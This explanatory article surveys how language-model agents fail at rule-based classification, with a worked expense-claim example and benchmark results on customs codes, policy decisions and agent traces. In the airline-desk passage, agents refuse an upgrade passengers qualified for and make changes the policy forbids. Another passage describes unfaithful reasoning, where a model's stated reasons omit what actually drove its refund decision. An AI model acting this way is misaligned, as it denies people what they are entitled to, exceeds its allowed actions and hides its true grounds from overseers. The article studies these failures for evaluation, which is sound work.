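# Failure modes of language-model agents in rule-based classification

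## What a rule-based classification task asks of an agent

Rule-based classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of labels by applying written rules, including their exceptions and order of precedence. A customs broker does this when choosing the tariff code for a parcel, as does a claims clerk deciding whether a warranty covers a cracked screen. Companies and researchers now give work of this kind to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and to agents that run on such models. Agents make many kinds of mistakes in this work, including three that concern their reasoning more than their knowledge: deciding too early, changing a right answer on a second look, and writing reasoning steps that sound right but are false.

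The rules come from very different sources. Customs codes follow the Harmonized System, an international catalogue of goods. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading, and each country sets any further digits. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on products from an online marketplace, lists six decision rules for choosing a code. The classifier must apply them in order without skipping any.

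Annotation codebooks do a similar job in the social sciences. They define categories, usually with examples, so that different coders sort the same texts in the same way. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) gave models codebooks for parliamentary speeches and newspaper excerpts. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used a codebook to classify promises in messages from economics experiments.

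Companies use policies to decide refunds, warranty claims and loans. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny such requests under short numbered criteria paraphrased from the public policies of Airbnb, eBay, Apple and others. Legal tests tend to have exceptions to their exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) study rules of the form "A is required UNLESS B applies, UNLESS C overrides B", some from British immigration requirements and some from an insurance wording they constructed.

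### The agent, the trace and the gold label

A language model can classify a case in a single reply. An agent is a language model run in a loop, so it takes several steps before it answers. It can read documents, call tools such as a search of the tariff schedule, and use the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software that runs the loop the agent harness and points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

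Each run leaves a trace, the full record of the agent's written reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as an end-to-end log. Because a model's output varies from run to run, traces for the same case can end in different labels.

Scoring the answers requires a gold label, the label that counts as correct. For the customs test, two experts coded each product. If they disagreed, a senior expert chose between their codes, and if neither code was valid, the team dropped the product. Another senior expert then recoded a random tenth of the set and disagreed on 2% of that sample.

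Gold labels are not always this good. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests of decision-making under written policies. In one test, on income tax, taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a certain subtraction gives zero or less, but the program that generated the reference answers omitted this rule. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers, so an agent that followed the form correctly in those cases would previously have been marked wrong.

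Some cases have no single right answer. Xiao and Cai treat a task as a policy, a question and a set of case facts, and argue that a single reference answer is justified only when the policy and the facts determine it. Yao and colleagues picked requests that a model sometimes decided one way and sometimes the other. Three annotators then judged 40 of these requests from the policy text alone, and for 35 the policy did not directly decide the answer. The annotators still agreed on labels through discussion, but a model that departs from such a label has not necessarily broken a rule.

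### Five steps and an expense claim

An agent classifies a case in five steps: it finds the relevant rules, establishes the facts, tests each condition in order, resolves exceptions and precedence, and reports the label. Lawyers use a coarser version, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists as issue, rule, application and conclusion.

The finer division is useful because a run can go wrong at one step and be sound at the others. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of reasoning over interlocking rules, one model applied several local rules but missed the one that combined their results. Another treated the absence of a written forbearance agreement as a reason that no interest was due, inverting the exception. The last step can also fail by itself. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model recognised that a loan fell under a policy exception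 but still marked the rule as met because the application had already mentioned the exception.

For example, a company might sort expense claims into "approve", "reject" and "refer", where "refer" sends the claim to a manager. Staff would test each claim against the rules in order, and the first rule that applies would determine its category.

1. Reject a claim without a receipt, unless it is under 20 euros.
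2. Refer a claim over 500 euros.
3. Refer a claim from a contractor.
4. Approve every other claim.

A contractor claims 18 euros for a taxi ride and has no receipt. The missing receipt meets the condition of rule 1, but the exception applies because the amount is under 20 euros. The exception covers only rule 1, so the agent still has to check the rules below it. Rule 2 does not apply to 18 euros. Rule 3 applies because the claimant is a contractor, so the right label is "refer". The label would be "reject" if the ride had cost 25 euros, and "approve" if an employee had claimed the 18 euros.

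### Three ways to get it wrong

Yang and colleagues named all three failures together, in a list of six that they drew from agents' attempts at customs codes.

An agent decides prematurely when it settles on a label before checking every rule and fact that could change it. On the taxi claim, the agent sees that the receipt is missing and answers "reject" without checking whether the 20-euro exception applies. Simpson and colleagues describe a similar failure they call exemption anchoring, in which the main route to eligibility fails and the model does not properly evaluate the other routes.

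An agent can decide prematurely even in a long run. One of the customs agents had to classify a PU leather camera case, which is a plastic article under the gold label. The agent assumed a different heading in its first search and never questioned it in later turns. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this failure premature closure in *LexAgentHallu*, a test of agents on Chinese law. They apply the term when an agent, once committed to an answer, gives no real consideration to the alternatives, and they expressly exclude answers that open with the conclusion and then argue for it in full. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has a narrower category, premature stopping, for agents that answer before collecting all the evidence they need.

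An agent may skip checks and still give the right label. One that notices the word "contractor" and answers "refer" without looking at the receipt or the amount is correct about the 18-euro ride. The same answer would be wrong for an 80-euro ride without a receipt, which rule 1 rejects. Yang and colleagues define the failure as commitment to an incorrect path, so this excludes a correct answer reached by luck, even though the agent skipped the same checks.

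Unnecessary self-correction is reopening an answer that was already right, and it does harm when the new answer is wrong. Here the agent works through the rules and reaches "refer". It then writes that a manager hardly needs to see an 18-euro taxi fare and changes the label to "approve", although it has received no new fact or rule. If it had reached "refer" again, the second look would only have taken extra time. The related term "intrinsic self-correction" covers any revision a model makes to its own answer without new outside information, including revisions that fix a mistake. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024) describes it as letting the model "think and answer again".

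To establish this failure, a reader has to find the earlier, correct answer in the trace. The published customs example concerns a forklift safety cage, which belongs with forklift parts. Google's Gemini Deep Research classified the cage by its material, steel, on the grounds that it was an accessory and therefore not a part. Yang and colleagues label this unnecessary self-correction, but they print only the agent's final code, so the agent may never have reached the correct answer.

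A reasoning hallucination is a step that reads plausibly but misstates a rule or a fact, or does not follow from the steps before it. The expense agent would misstate a rule if it approved the ride on the grounds that claims under 20 euros are exempt from all review, since the policy has no such exemption. It would misstate a fact if it wrote that the claimant was an employee, and it would draw an invalid inference if it argued that the claim must be approved because rule 1 does not reject it.

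An agent can state its premises accurately and still draw an invalid inference from them. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play poker and write down their reasoning in labelled lines. One agent estimated its equity, its expected share of the pot, at 0.42 and the share it needed to break even at 0.167. It correctly restated its rule, which was to raise whenever its equity exceeded the break-even share by more than 0.05, but it called instead of raising.

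### Right labels and false reasons

An agent can reach a correct label through a false step. Suppose the expense agent writes that small claims without a receipt go to a manager, and answers "refer". The policy has no such rule, but the label is correct, so a scorer that compares only labels will pass the run. The same false step would lead the agent to refer an employee's 18-euro ride that should be approved.

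Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens to legal agents. Among correct answers to their objective questions, an average of 68% had at least one error about the law or its application in the trace, and 37% had at least one procedural error, such as a misread tool result. The questions were hard because the team kept only closed questions that six other models failed on all four attempts. A language model did the judging, though its verdicts matched those of legal experts about 87% of the time.

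Conventional programs can be right for the wrong reason as well. In one tax case, a woman may claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her dependent father. Xiao and Cai found that the reference program for this case counted the father twice and left out the woman, which still gave the correct total of $4,000.

Reasoning hallucination is easy to confuse with unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that does not reflect what produced the answer, whether or not its steps are true. If the expense agent recites the four rules correctly and answers "refer", but chose that answer because of a note in the file that the last ten taxi claims had all been referred, its reasoning is unfaithful even though every step is true. An agent that invents an exemption for small claims and approves the ride because of it has hallucinated a rule, but its reasoning is faithful because it reflects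 how the agent decided.

Anyone with the policy and the case file can check whether a step is true, but unfaithfulness can be detected only by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Yao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though they do not describe it as a test of faithfulness. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash an Airbnb guest's request for a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes, along with three similar past cases. The model approved the refund in all six decisions when the past cases were marked as approved, and in none of six when the same cases were marked as denied. In the reason they quote from one of the six approvals, the model cites the criterion on advertised amenities that do not function. It does not mention how the past cases were marked, which was the only thing that had changed.

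### Why written rules make the failures visible

In open-ended work it is often unclear whether an agent has failed in any of these ways. Anthropic observes that experts may disagree on whether a piece of research is comprehensive, and that what counts as correct depends on the research's purpose. If a research agent stops after six sources, a critic who thinks it stopped too soon has to argue for a standard first. When the expense agent rejects the taxi claim, the critic can point to the clause it failed to test. Similarly, nobody can call a revised answer harmful without knowing that the earlier one was right. Wang turned to poker because a negotiation has no objectively correct move, whereas in poker a program can compute a reference action for every decision from the cards and the odds.

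Rules also determine in advance which changes to a case should affect its label. If the taxi fare rises from 18 to 25 euros, the label must change to "reject". An agent that still answers "refer" has mishandled rule 1, whatever it writes about the receipt in its reasoning. A different pick-up address must not change the label.

Failures are harder to count than to see because one run can contain several. An agent may reach "refer", reopen the question, invent an exemption for small claims and approve the ride, which is an unnecessary self-correction based on a reasoning hallucination. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, therefore allows more than one failure label for a run when several failures contributed to the result. Zhou and colleagues let a single step count as both an error of law and an error of procedure. As a result, totals by category can exceed the number of failed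 runs.

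## How accurately agents apply written rules

Customs classification is a good test of how often agents misapply written rules, because the rules are public and apply in a set order. The World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains the Harmonized System and publishes six General Rules of Interpretation with it. Under Rule 1, the wording of the headings and the legal notes to each section and chapter comes first, and the later rules apply only as far as that wording allows. Rule 2 puts unfinished or unassembled goods under the heading for the finished article, so a bicycle without a saddle and tyres still counts as a bicycle. It also extends headings that name a material to goods made partly of that material.

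Rule 3 assigns goods that fit two or more headings to the most specific one. If none is more specific, the goods go under the heading for the material or component that gives them their essential character. If that test also fails, they go under whichever of those headings comes last in numerical order. Under Rule 4, goods that fit no heading go under the heading for the goods they most resemble. Rule 5 covers cases and packaging. Rule 6 repeats the procedure for subheadings, comparing only those at the same level.

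The WCO's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* illustrates Rule 3 with a hairdressing set of electric clippers, a comb, scissors, a brush and a towel in a leather case. Each article has its own heading. Because each heading describes only part of the set, the headings count as equally specific, and the classifier must then decide which article gives the set its essential character. The clippers do, so the whole set goes under their heading, 85.10. A bottle of spirits packed with a bottle of wine is not a set under this rule, so each bottle keeps its own heading. An agent that starts with essential character, or stops at the first plausible heading, can cite a real rule and still choose the wrong code.

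### Scores on the customs test

In HSCodeComp, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2025, the best agent gave the correct ten-digit code for 46.8% of the 632 products, compared with 95.0% for experienced human experts. The agent used the open-source framework SmolAgents and OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to search tools and product photographs. Its accuracy fell with each additional pair of digits, as did GPT-5's when it had the same photographs but no tools.

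| Digits that must match | GPT-5 without tools | Best agent (GPT-5 with tools) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (chapter) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 4 (heading) | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| 6 (subheading) | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 46.8% |

The tools added almost 18 points at ten digits but only about two at six. An agent does much of the work of choosing between headings in the first six digits, while the last four are national subdivisions that it can look up. Search therefore seems to have supplied codes that the model did not know, without much improving its choice between headings. Errors also compounded. When the agent had every digit right so far, it got the next two right in 84 to 89% of cases, and four steps at that rate are enough to lower accuracy from 82% to 47%.

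When Yang and colleagues added the experts' six decision rules to the agent's instructions, its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%. A second agent's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.0% and a third's did not change, so the team left the rules out. They conclude that agents struggle to use human-written decision rules. The evidence is weak, because the three-point drop amounts to 19 products and GPT-5 may already have learned the general rules.

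Tools did change the kind of mistake. Models without them more often gave codes that had expired or never existed, whereas agents' wrong answers were mostly valid, current codes that didn't fit the product. Yang and colleagues ran a text-only version of the agent up to 16 times per product and took the most common answer. The gain was negligible, which suggests that many of its errors were consistent rather than random. Asking it to review and revise its own work left accuracy almost unchanged, at 42.6% compared with 42.7% before. Another agent, WebSailor, often worked out a full code before its first search. Its score rose from 35.4% to 40.8% when the team made it search immediately.

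*ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) reports similar figures for 200 products taken from US customs rulings, the binding decisions that importers request when a code is in doubt. GPT-5 got 25% of them right at ten digits and 55.5% at six, compared with 29.0% and 56.3% on HSCodeComp when working from text alone. Yuvraj and Devarakonda also trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on about 18,000 other rulings. It beat GPT-5 by 15 points at ten digits but by only two at six, so most of its advantage again lay in the last four digits, which are specific to the US.

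All these scores date from autumn 2025, and OpenAI alone has released several stronger models since then.

### A fixed workflow, and the labels it disagreed with

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for the same products. The system splits the work into six stages and fixes their order in advance, which leaves the model much less to plan.

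1. A model extracts the product's material, form, function and other features from the description.
2. A search retrieves about forty candidate headings.
3. The model cuts these to about ten, going by the heading texts alone.
4. It reads the section and chapter notes for the survivors, drops any heading that a note excludes, and ranks the best three.
5. It chooses a subheading.
6. It scores the three best codes, with arguments for and against each, and quotes the notes it relied on.

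With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus, the workflow classified 75.0% of the products correctly at four digits and 64.2% at six. The best agent of October 2025 had reached 72.1% and 62.4%. The improvement is small, although Zhang and colleagues achieved it with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The workflow has no ten-digit score because it follows the Chinese tariff, which shares only the first six digits with the American one.

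The workflow shows more about where errors arise, because each stage leaves a separate output. Zhang and colleagues traced all 158 wrong headings to a stage. The search had missed the right heading in 35 cases. In 102 cases, almost two-thirds, the model kept the right heading in the stage 4 ranking but put another one first. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to missed priority rules. For example, the workflow classified filament for 3D printers by its polymer, PLA. The notes to Chapter 39 give priority to form, so plastic monofilament as thick as this has its own heading whatever the polymer. In terms of the five steps of a classification, the workflow usually found the relevant rules, and most of its errors were in deciding which rule took precedence.

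These counts treat the published labels as correct. To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues audited the 226 products for which the workflow's six-digit code differed from the label's. A language model first judged each case from the text of the rules, and an expert with customs training then confirmed or overrode its judgement.

| Verdict | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules better support the workflow's code | 96 |
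| The rules better support the published label | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or label is faulty | 13 |

One of the 96 is a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. Heading 39.19 names self-adhesive plastic film, and 39.26 is a residual heading for other plastic articles, so the more specific 39.19 should apply under Rule 3. The published label is under 39.26, so choosing that heading scores a point on HSCodeComp. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues give choosing 39.26 for this kind of film as an example of a typical mistake by models without a workflow.

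If the 96 products and the 13 faulty ones no longer count as errors, the workflow's accuracy at six digits rises from 64.2% to 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues report 85.8%, which does not follow from their own counts. Even 81.5% may be too high. The audit covered only products where the workflow and the label disagreed, so it missed any where both made the same mistake. It could therefore raise the score but not lower it. The expert saw the model's verdict before giving one. Some of the published cases are also self-contradictory. For example, the audit counts the workflow's code for a bicycle padlock, 8301.10, as a mistake, but the written reason is that 8301.10 is the subheading for padlocks.

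Zhang and colleagues call the audit preliminary, and it conflicts with the earlier check by Yang and colleagues, in which a senior expert disagreed with only 2% of the sampled labels. The 96 products are 15% of the test. The human score of 95% doesn't show which check is right, because experts who follow the same conventions as the labellers would repeat their mistakes. Agents probably do somewhat better on this test than their scores indicate, and a two-point difference between two systems means very little.

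Some descriptions omit the fact that decides the classification. In one case from *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), a small language model classified a shipment of tyres from a text that gave the brand, Pirelli, but not the type of vehicle. The model had 99% confidence in every digit of its code except the fifth, which separates car tyres from bus and lorry tyres. It chose the wrong fifth digit, with 33% confidence. A customs officer would ask the importer which vehicles the tyres were for, but a model gets no credit for asking on a test that accepts only a code.

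### Finding the rules and applying them

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that shows whether an agent failed to find the right rule or failed to apply it, which a customs score does not show. The test has 240 problems about tax, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, games and the database system PostgreSQL. The facts of each problem are scattered across several files, such as spreadsheets, logs and forms, and an average of nine rules bear on the answer. Two reviewers independently solved every problem. Only 184 problems passed this review at first, and the team revised the rest until they passed too.

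Yuan and colleagues ran agents on 11 models in three settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average in each.

| Setting | What the agent receives besides the case files | What it must produce | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule identification | The original rule documents | The rules that apply and how they depend on one another | 62.47 |
| Rule deduction | The correct rules and their dependencies | The answer | 60.43 |
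| End to end | The original rule documents | The answer | 55.29 |

In the two settings that ask for an answer, a language model judge marks the answer as 1 or 0 and separately rates the reasoning on its facts, application of the rules, calculations and evidence. The score is the product of the two. A correct answer with reasoning rated at 80% scores 80 points, and a wrong answer scores 0 however good the reasoning. A model's average score can therefore be lower than its percentage of correct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 55.29, so it answered at least 55% of the problems correctly, and probably more. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.85, compared with about 0.94 between two people, which makes it a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a human judge. Each figure is an average of three runs, so it doesn't show how much a model's results vary between runs.

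When Yuan and colleagues gave seven models the correct rules, scores rose by only four to eight points, with GPT-6.1 Sol gaining five. The agents still missed most of the points they had lost without those rules. In one game problem, for example, two agents found the same rule about a protective ward. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised that the ward is used up the first time it triggers, but an agent on Qwen3.8-Flash kept treating it as active and carried the error through the events that followed.

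Yuan and colleagues also sorted GPT-6.1 Sol's failed end-to-end runs by their first decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the agent had the evidence it needed but chose the wrong set of rules. If that choice causes over half of the failures, supplying the rules should fix far more runs than the five-point gain reflects. One explanation is that an agent given a list of rules with exceptions must still decide which of them apply to the facts. Another is that fixing the first error in a run often exposes a second. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, saw this happen with agents that handle medical records. After they improved the tools, the number of runs that failed because the agent overlooked part of a patient's history fell from ten to none. But the agents then read so much more that four runs hit the length limit, which none had done before.

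Scores in RuleTrek also fall steeply as the number of rules grows. Averaged over the 11 models, the end-to-end score was 76.5 for problems with at most three rules and 23.6 for those with 14 or more. A constant chance of error on each rule would produce a drop of roughly this size. An agent that applies each rule correctly 90% of the time would apply all of them correctly in 73% of problems with three rules and 23% of problems with 14.

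The number of rules cannot fully explain the decline. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86 on tax problems, which average 12 rules, but 27 on procurement problems, which average fewer than nine. PostgreSQL problems have the most rules and are among the hardest, so part of the decline may be due to the subject rather than the number of rules.

### Rules in a crowded context

Agents sometimes misapply rules they have already found, in part because of everything else they are reading at the time. Song and colleagues studied 142 failed runs by agents on three older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. Some of the agents worked at a simulated airline desk, where whether a passenger can change a booking depends on the cabin, the time of purchase and the passenger's membership. Broken rules accounted for half of o3's failures on this task and 21% of GPT-4.1's.

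The models could apply these rules correctly when they saw them in isolation, but broke them in full runs, where the context also held general instructions, the conversation and the output of earlier tool calls. Some agents made changes that the policy forbids, and others told passengers they could not have an upgrade they qualified for. Similarly, a model that had miscalculated an average in a long run consistently got it right when the prompt contained only the list of numbers.

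Song and colleagues responded by moving the rule checks out of the model and into the tools. The booking tool rejected forbidden changes, and the reservation record showed whether the passenger could change it. These checks and other improvements to the tools raised the success rate on airline tasks by about 10% on average, but the checks may not have been responsible. In the 30 airline tasks used to design the changes, GPT-4.1 broke a rule three times before the changes and three times after. It improved because it made fewer mistakes in finding records and processing what the tools returned.

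### Reading the facts and still deciding wrongly

A crowded context could make an agent misread a fact, or follow the wrong rule despite knowing every fact. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, distinguished these errors by questioning models about fixed points in agents' runs. They gave a model the goal, the history so far, any rules and the possible actions, and asked it to choose the next action. In separate requests about the same point, they asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or whether the policy permitted a certain step.

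Of the 18 systems tested, 17 choose from a list of options in a single pass without writing any reasoning, so they work quite differently from the customs agents. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, reasons before it answers.

Li and colleagues compared systems' factual answers and decisions in 19,663 such states, most of them from simulated household tasks, games and customer service. In the six most accurate systems, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, 73 to 85% of wrong decisions came after the system had answered every factual question correctly. But these systems got all the facts right in 83 to 94% of states, so most of their wrong decisions would occur in those states even if misreading the facts had no effect on decisions. Misreading clearly did have an effect, since GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrongly in 30% of the states it misread and about 10% of the others.

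Li and colleagues computed the best moves exactly in three simulators and found that many of the choices GPT-6.1 Sol was marked wrong for after correct reading were as good as the reference action. The shares were 34%, 64% and 96% in the three simulators.

#### When factual questions can support a diagnosis

The comparison also depends on asking about the facts that determine the label. Suppose an auditor asks the expense agent about the receipt and amount for the contractor's 18-euro taxi claim. The agent answers both questions correctly but approves the claim instead of labelling it "refer". The auditor cannot tell whether the agent misapplied the rule on contractors or failed to identify the claimant as one, because an employee's claim would produce the same two answers but need a different label.

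Li and colleagues turned this into a test that can be run without any model. It takes a group of states, S, in which the factual questions all have the same correct answers. If G(s) is the set of correct actions in state s, the questions are sufficient for the group when

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over every s in S.

At least one action must be correct in all of the group's states. It is not enough for every two states to share a correct action. If the correct actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third, each pair shares an action but no action is correct in all three. When every case has exactly one right label, as with expense claims, the test is simply that two cases with the same answers must have the same label. The auditor could pass this test by also asking whether the claimant is a contractor.

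If the questions cover every fact the decision depends on, a model that answers them correctly but decides wrongly has failed to use facts it could report. Otherwise, the model may have missed a fact that nobody asked about. Researchers can verify this coverage in a small simulated world by checking every state. In natural data they can only look for counterexamples, and finding none does not prove that the questions cover everything.

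#### Letting code combine the answers

Li and colleagues constructed 1,200 states of their own to get cases that pass the test. Each state has four ordered rules and a default action, and the model must apply the first rule whose condition holds, as in the expense policy. The history establishes eight facts, four of which matter to the rules. Each of the other four makes an irrelevant action look appropriate.

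JEV, a commercial single-pass model, answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given the facts in a short list without the history, but in only 79% of states when given the history itself. Adding the four relevant facts to the end of the history raised this to 97%, while adding the four irrelevant ones lowered it to 75%. In half of its 251 mistakes, JEV skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition also held. In most of the rest, it followed one of the distractions. These results support Song and colleagues' account of crowded contexts, and the experiment is cleaner because only the text around the rules and facts changed.

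Other models behaved differently. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also without written reasoning, chose correctly in 99% of states from the history alone. The weakest of the models that could read the facts chose correctly in 55%.

Most of the models could report the facts, so Li and colleagues tried having a program make the decision. The program applied the four rules in order to a model's own answers to the factual questions, and its accuracy was between 96% and 100% for the four models whose results they report. One of these, Clef, from the internet company Cloudflare, answered all the factual questions correctly in 1,197 of the 1,200 states. Given those answers alongside the history, Clef still chose the right action only 75% of the time, while the program reached 100% from the same answers. Clef therefore had trouble using the facts, much like Wang's poker agent, which restated its rule and then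 broke it.

The method requires extra requests, but a system does not have to use it for every case. JEV outputs a confidence with each choice, and Li and colleagues asked it again, with its own factual answers attached, only when that confidence was below 0.7. This raised JEV's accuracy from 79% to 93% and required a second decision in 38% of states.

GPT-6.1 Sol was an exception. It chose correctly in 93% of the constructed states when given the history and in all of them when given the list of facts. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had also got at least one relevant fact wrong. Showing it its own answers about the facts before it decided made almost no difference, because those answers repeated the misreadings. For a model that reasons first, checking the facts may be the better remedy, since a program that applies the rules perfectly will still give a wrong label if it is given a wrong fact.

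The gains were also much smaller on the original states, whose questions had not been designed to settle the decision. On a sample of 2,783 of these states, most systems improved by two to five points when shown their own factual answers. More facts were less likely to help with customer-service policies, because the models already had the facts but did not consistently act on them. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. Four of the stronger models answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, yet they switched to the new action in only 22 to 57% of cases.

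A program could take over that last step where the policy's conditions are plainly true or false, such as whether a claim exceeds 500 euros. Only part of the tariff works this way. Code can make an agent consider the most specific heading before essential character, but a person or a model still has to judge that the clippers, not the leather case, give the hairdressing set that character.

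## Answering before the evidence has been read

An agent that decides prematurely may answer without opening the decisive rule, exception or document, and this omission will be visible in the trace. This differs from misusing a fact, where the agent has at least seen the fact. An agent may also settle on a label in its written reasoning long before it answers, but detecting that takes other methods.

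### A test that works on a trace

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring agents on tasks with checkable answers, defines premature commitment strictly enough to apply the label to traces. The label, one of 17 in its error codebook, covers cases where an agent "commits or stops while an essential obligation remains unresolved". An annotator must point to the agent's own decision to stop and to the obligation it left open. To claim that the agent never checked something, the annotator needs the complete relevant part of the trace, because the check might be in a missing part. A stop forced by a limit on steps, tokens or time does not count, and neither does a wrong answer by itself.

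The expense agent that rejects the taxi claim without checking the 20-euro exception meets this test if it chose to stop while it still had steps left. If the harness had cut the run off at that point and taken "reject" as the answer, the error would be coded separately, as budget exhaustion. If the agent had noted the fare of 18 euros and still written that the exception did not apply, it would have made a reasoning error.

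The unfinished check must also be able to change the answer. Rule 1 rejects an 80-euro claim without a receipt whoever makes it, so an agent doesn't need to ask whether the claimant is a contractor.

A related code, verification omission, applies when an agent submits a candidate answer without a necessary check. To avoid counting one error twice, Zhou and colleagues require evidence of premature commitment beyond the missing check. Annotators could easily disagree about whether a trace meets that requirement. Two people who labelled 42 failed traces agreed on 86.8% of their yes-or-no decisions, but most codes are absent from most traces, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures pool all 17 codes, so agreement on premature commitment could be higher or lower.

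Other researchers use similar names for slightly different things, such as "premature closure" in the test of legal agents and "premature termination" in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems.

### Searching without reading

It is easy to count how often an agent skips reading when searching and reading are separate actions. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that returned snippets of five passages and another that opened a passage in full. An expense agent with these tools might see the snippet "Reject a claim without a receipt", cut off before the exception. The questions came from three public datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and each question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage.

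Roh and Han sorted the wrong answers by what the agent had read. A wrong answer was a "discipline failure" if the agent had opened no passage, had taken its answer from a snippet alone, or had opened passages that covered less than 80% of the names and numbers in the question. A wrong answer was a failure after reading if the agent had opened at least one passage that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. The table gives discipline failures as a share of all questions, and each cell covers 1,000 questions.

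| Model and reasoning effort | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 12.8% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 13.3% | 22.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 4.5% | 5.7% | 21.7% |

At minimal effort on MuSiQue, the agent had opened nothing in 90% of its discipline failures. Medium effort removed more than half of the failures on every dataset, but extra thinking does not always lead to more reading. When Roh and Han allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,024 thinking tokens, the share of runs without any reading rose by 6, 25 and 43 percentage points on the three datasets, and correct answers fell by 44, 67 and 73 per thousand. These are all small models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

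Roh and Han argue that the two kinds of failure are largely separate because only 11 to 13% of the 3,807 wrong answers met both definitions, but that figure understates the overlap. More than half of the wrong answers come from MuSiQue, and the version Roh and Han used does not mark the supporting passages, so none of those answers could count as a failure after reading. On the other two datasets, 25 to 29% of wrong answers met both definitions, and 72% came after the agent had opened a supporting passage. Some of these 72% were also premature, because they include answers given after the agent had opened only one of the two passages it needed.

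To test whether reading would have helped, Roh and Han changed the harness to reject any answer the agent gave before opening a passage and prompt it to open one. With GPT-5 mini at minimal effort, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.8% on HotpotQA, from 64.4% to 69.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 34.2% to 43.6% on MuSiQue. On the questions where the agent had previously opened nothing, the gains were 15 to 20 points. On HotpotQA, the agent had already answered 58% of those questions correctly from the snippets or from memory.

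The gate did more than add text to the model's context. When Roh and Han instead pasted the top-ranked passage into the conversation as a user message, accuracy did not change on HotpotQA, fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by 3.9 on MuSiQue. Part of the difference may come from the format, because in some runs the agent thanked the user for the extra context and never gave an answer.

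### Guesses in place of checks

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models on ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. One of the four recurring failures was acting without grounding, which means guessing something the model could have looked up with a tool. On the database tasks, IBM's Granite 4 Small typically began by querying a guessed table name, such as "orders" instead of "enterprise_orders".

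An agent can recover from a wrong table name with little harm because the database returns an error, but a wrong value in a query produces no error. In some runs, an agent filtered for the region "SW" without looking up which region codes the table used, got zero and reported it. An unread exception to a rule is more like the wrong region code, since nothing in the run alerts the agent to it. Even DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate of the three models, sometimes looked up the valid status codes after a query returned zero but did not do the same for location codes.

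Agents did much better when the instructions named the step they had missed. Granite 4 Small succeeded in 13 of 30 runs of one database task, and in all 30 when told to start with the tool for inspecting the schema (the layout of the tables). On a harder task, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 52.9% to 87.5% when told to examine the schema first and to answer zero if a company was missing from the database. The model had sometimes substituted a company with a similar name, so the second instruction accounts for part of that gain. Roig developed the categories while reading rather than in advance, so the study is better evidence that agents guess in this way than of how often they do.

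*Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) tests an agent on a task closer to classification, deciding whether a code change fixes a particular security vulnerability. The agent can open the public report on the vulnerability and search the code as it stood before the change. In the harder of two tests, it judged the ten changes that a program had ranked as most likely to fix each vulnerability. With its best model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, the agent recognised 98% of the true fixes among them, but only 39% of the changes it accepted were fixes.

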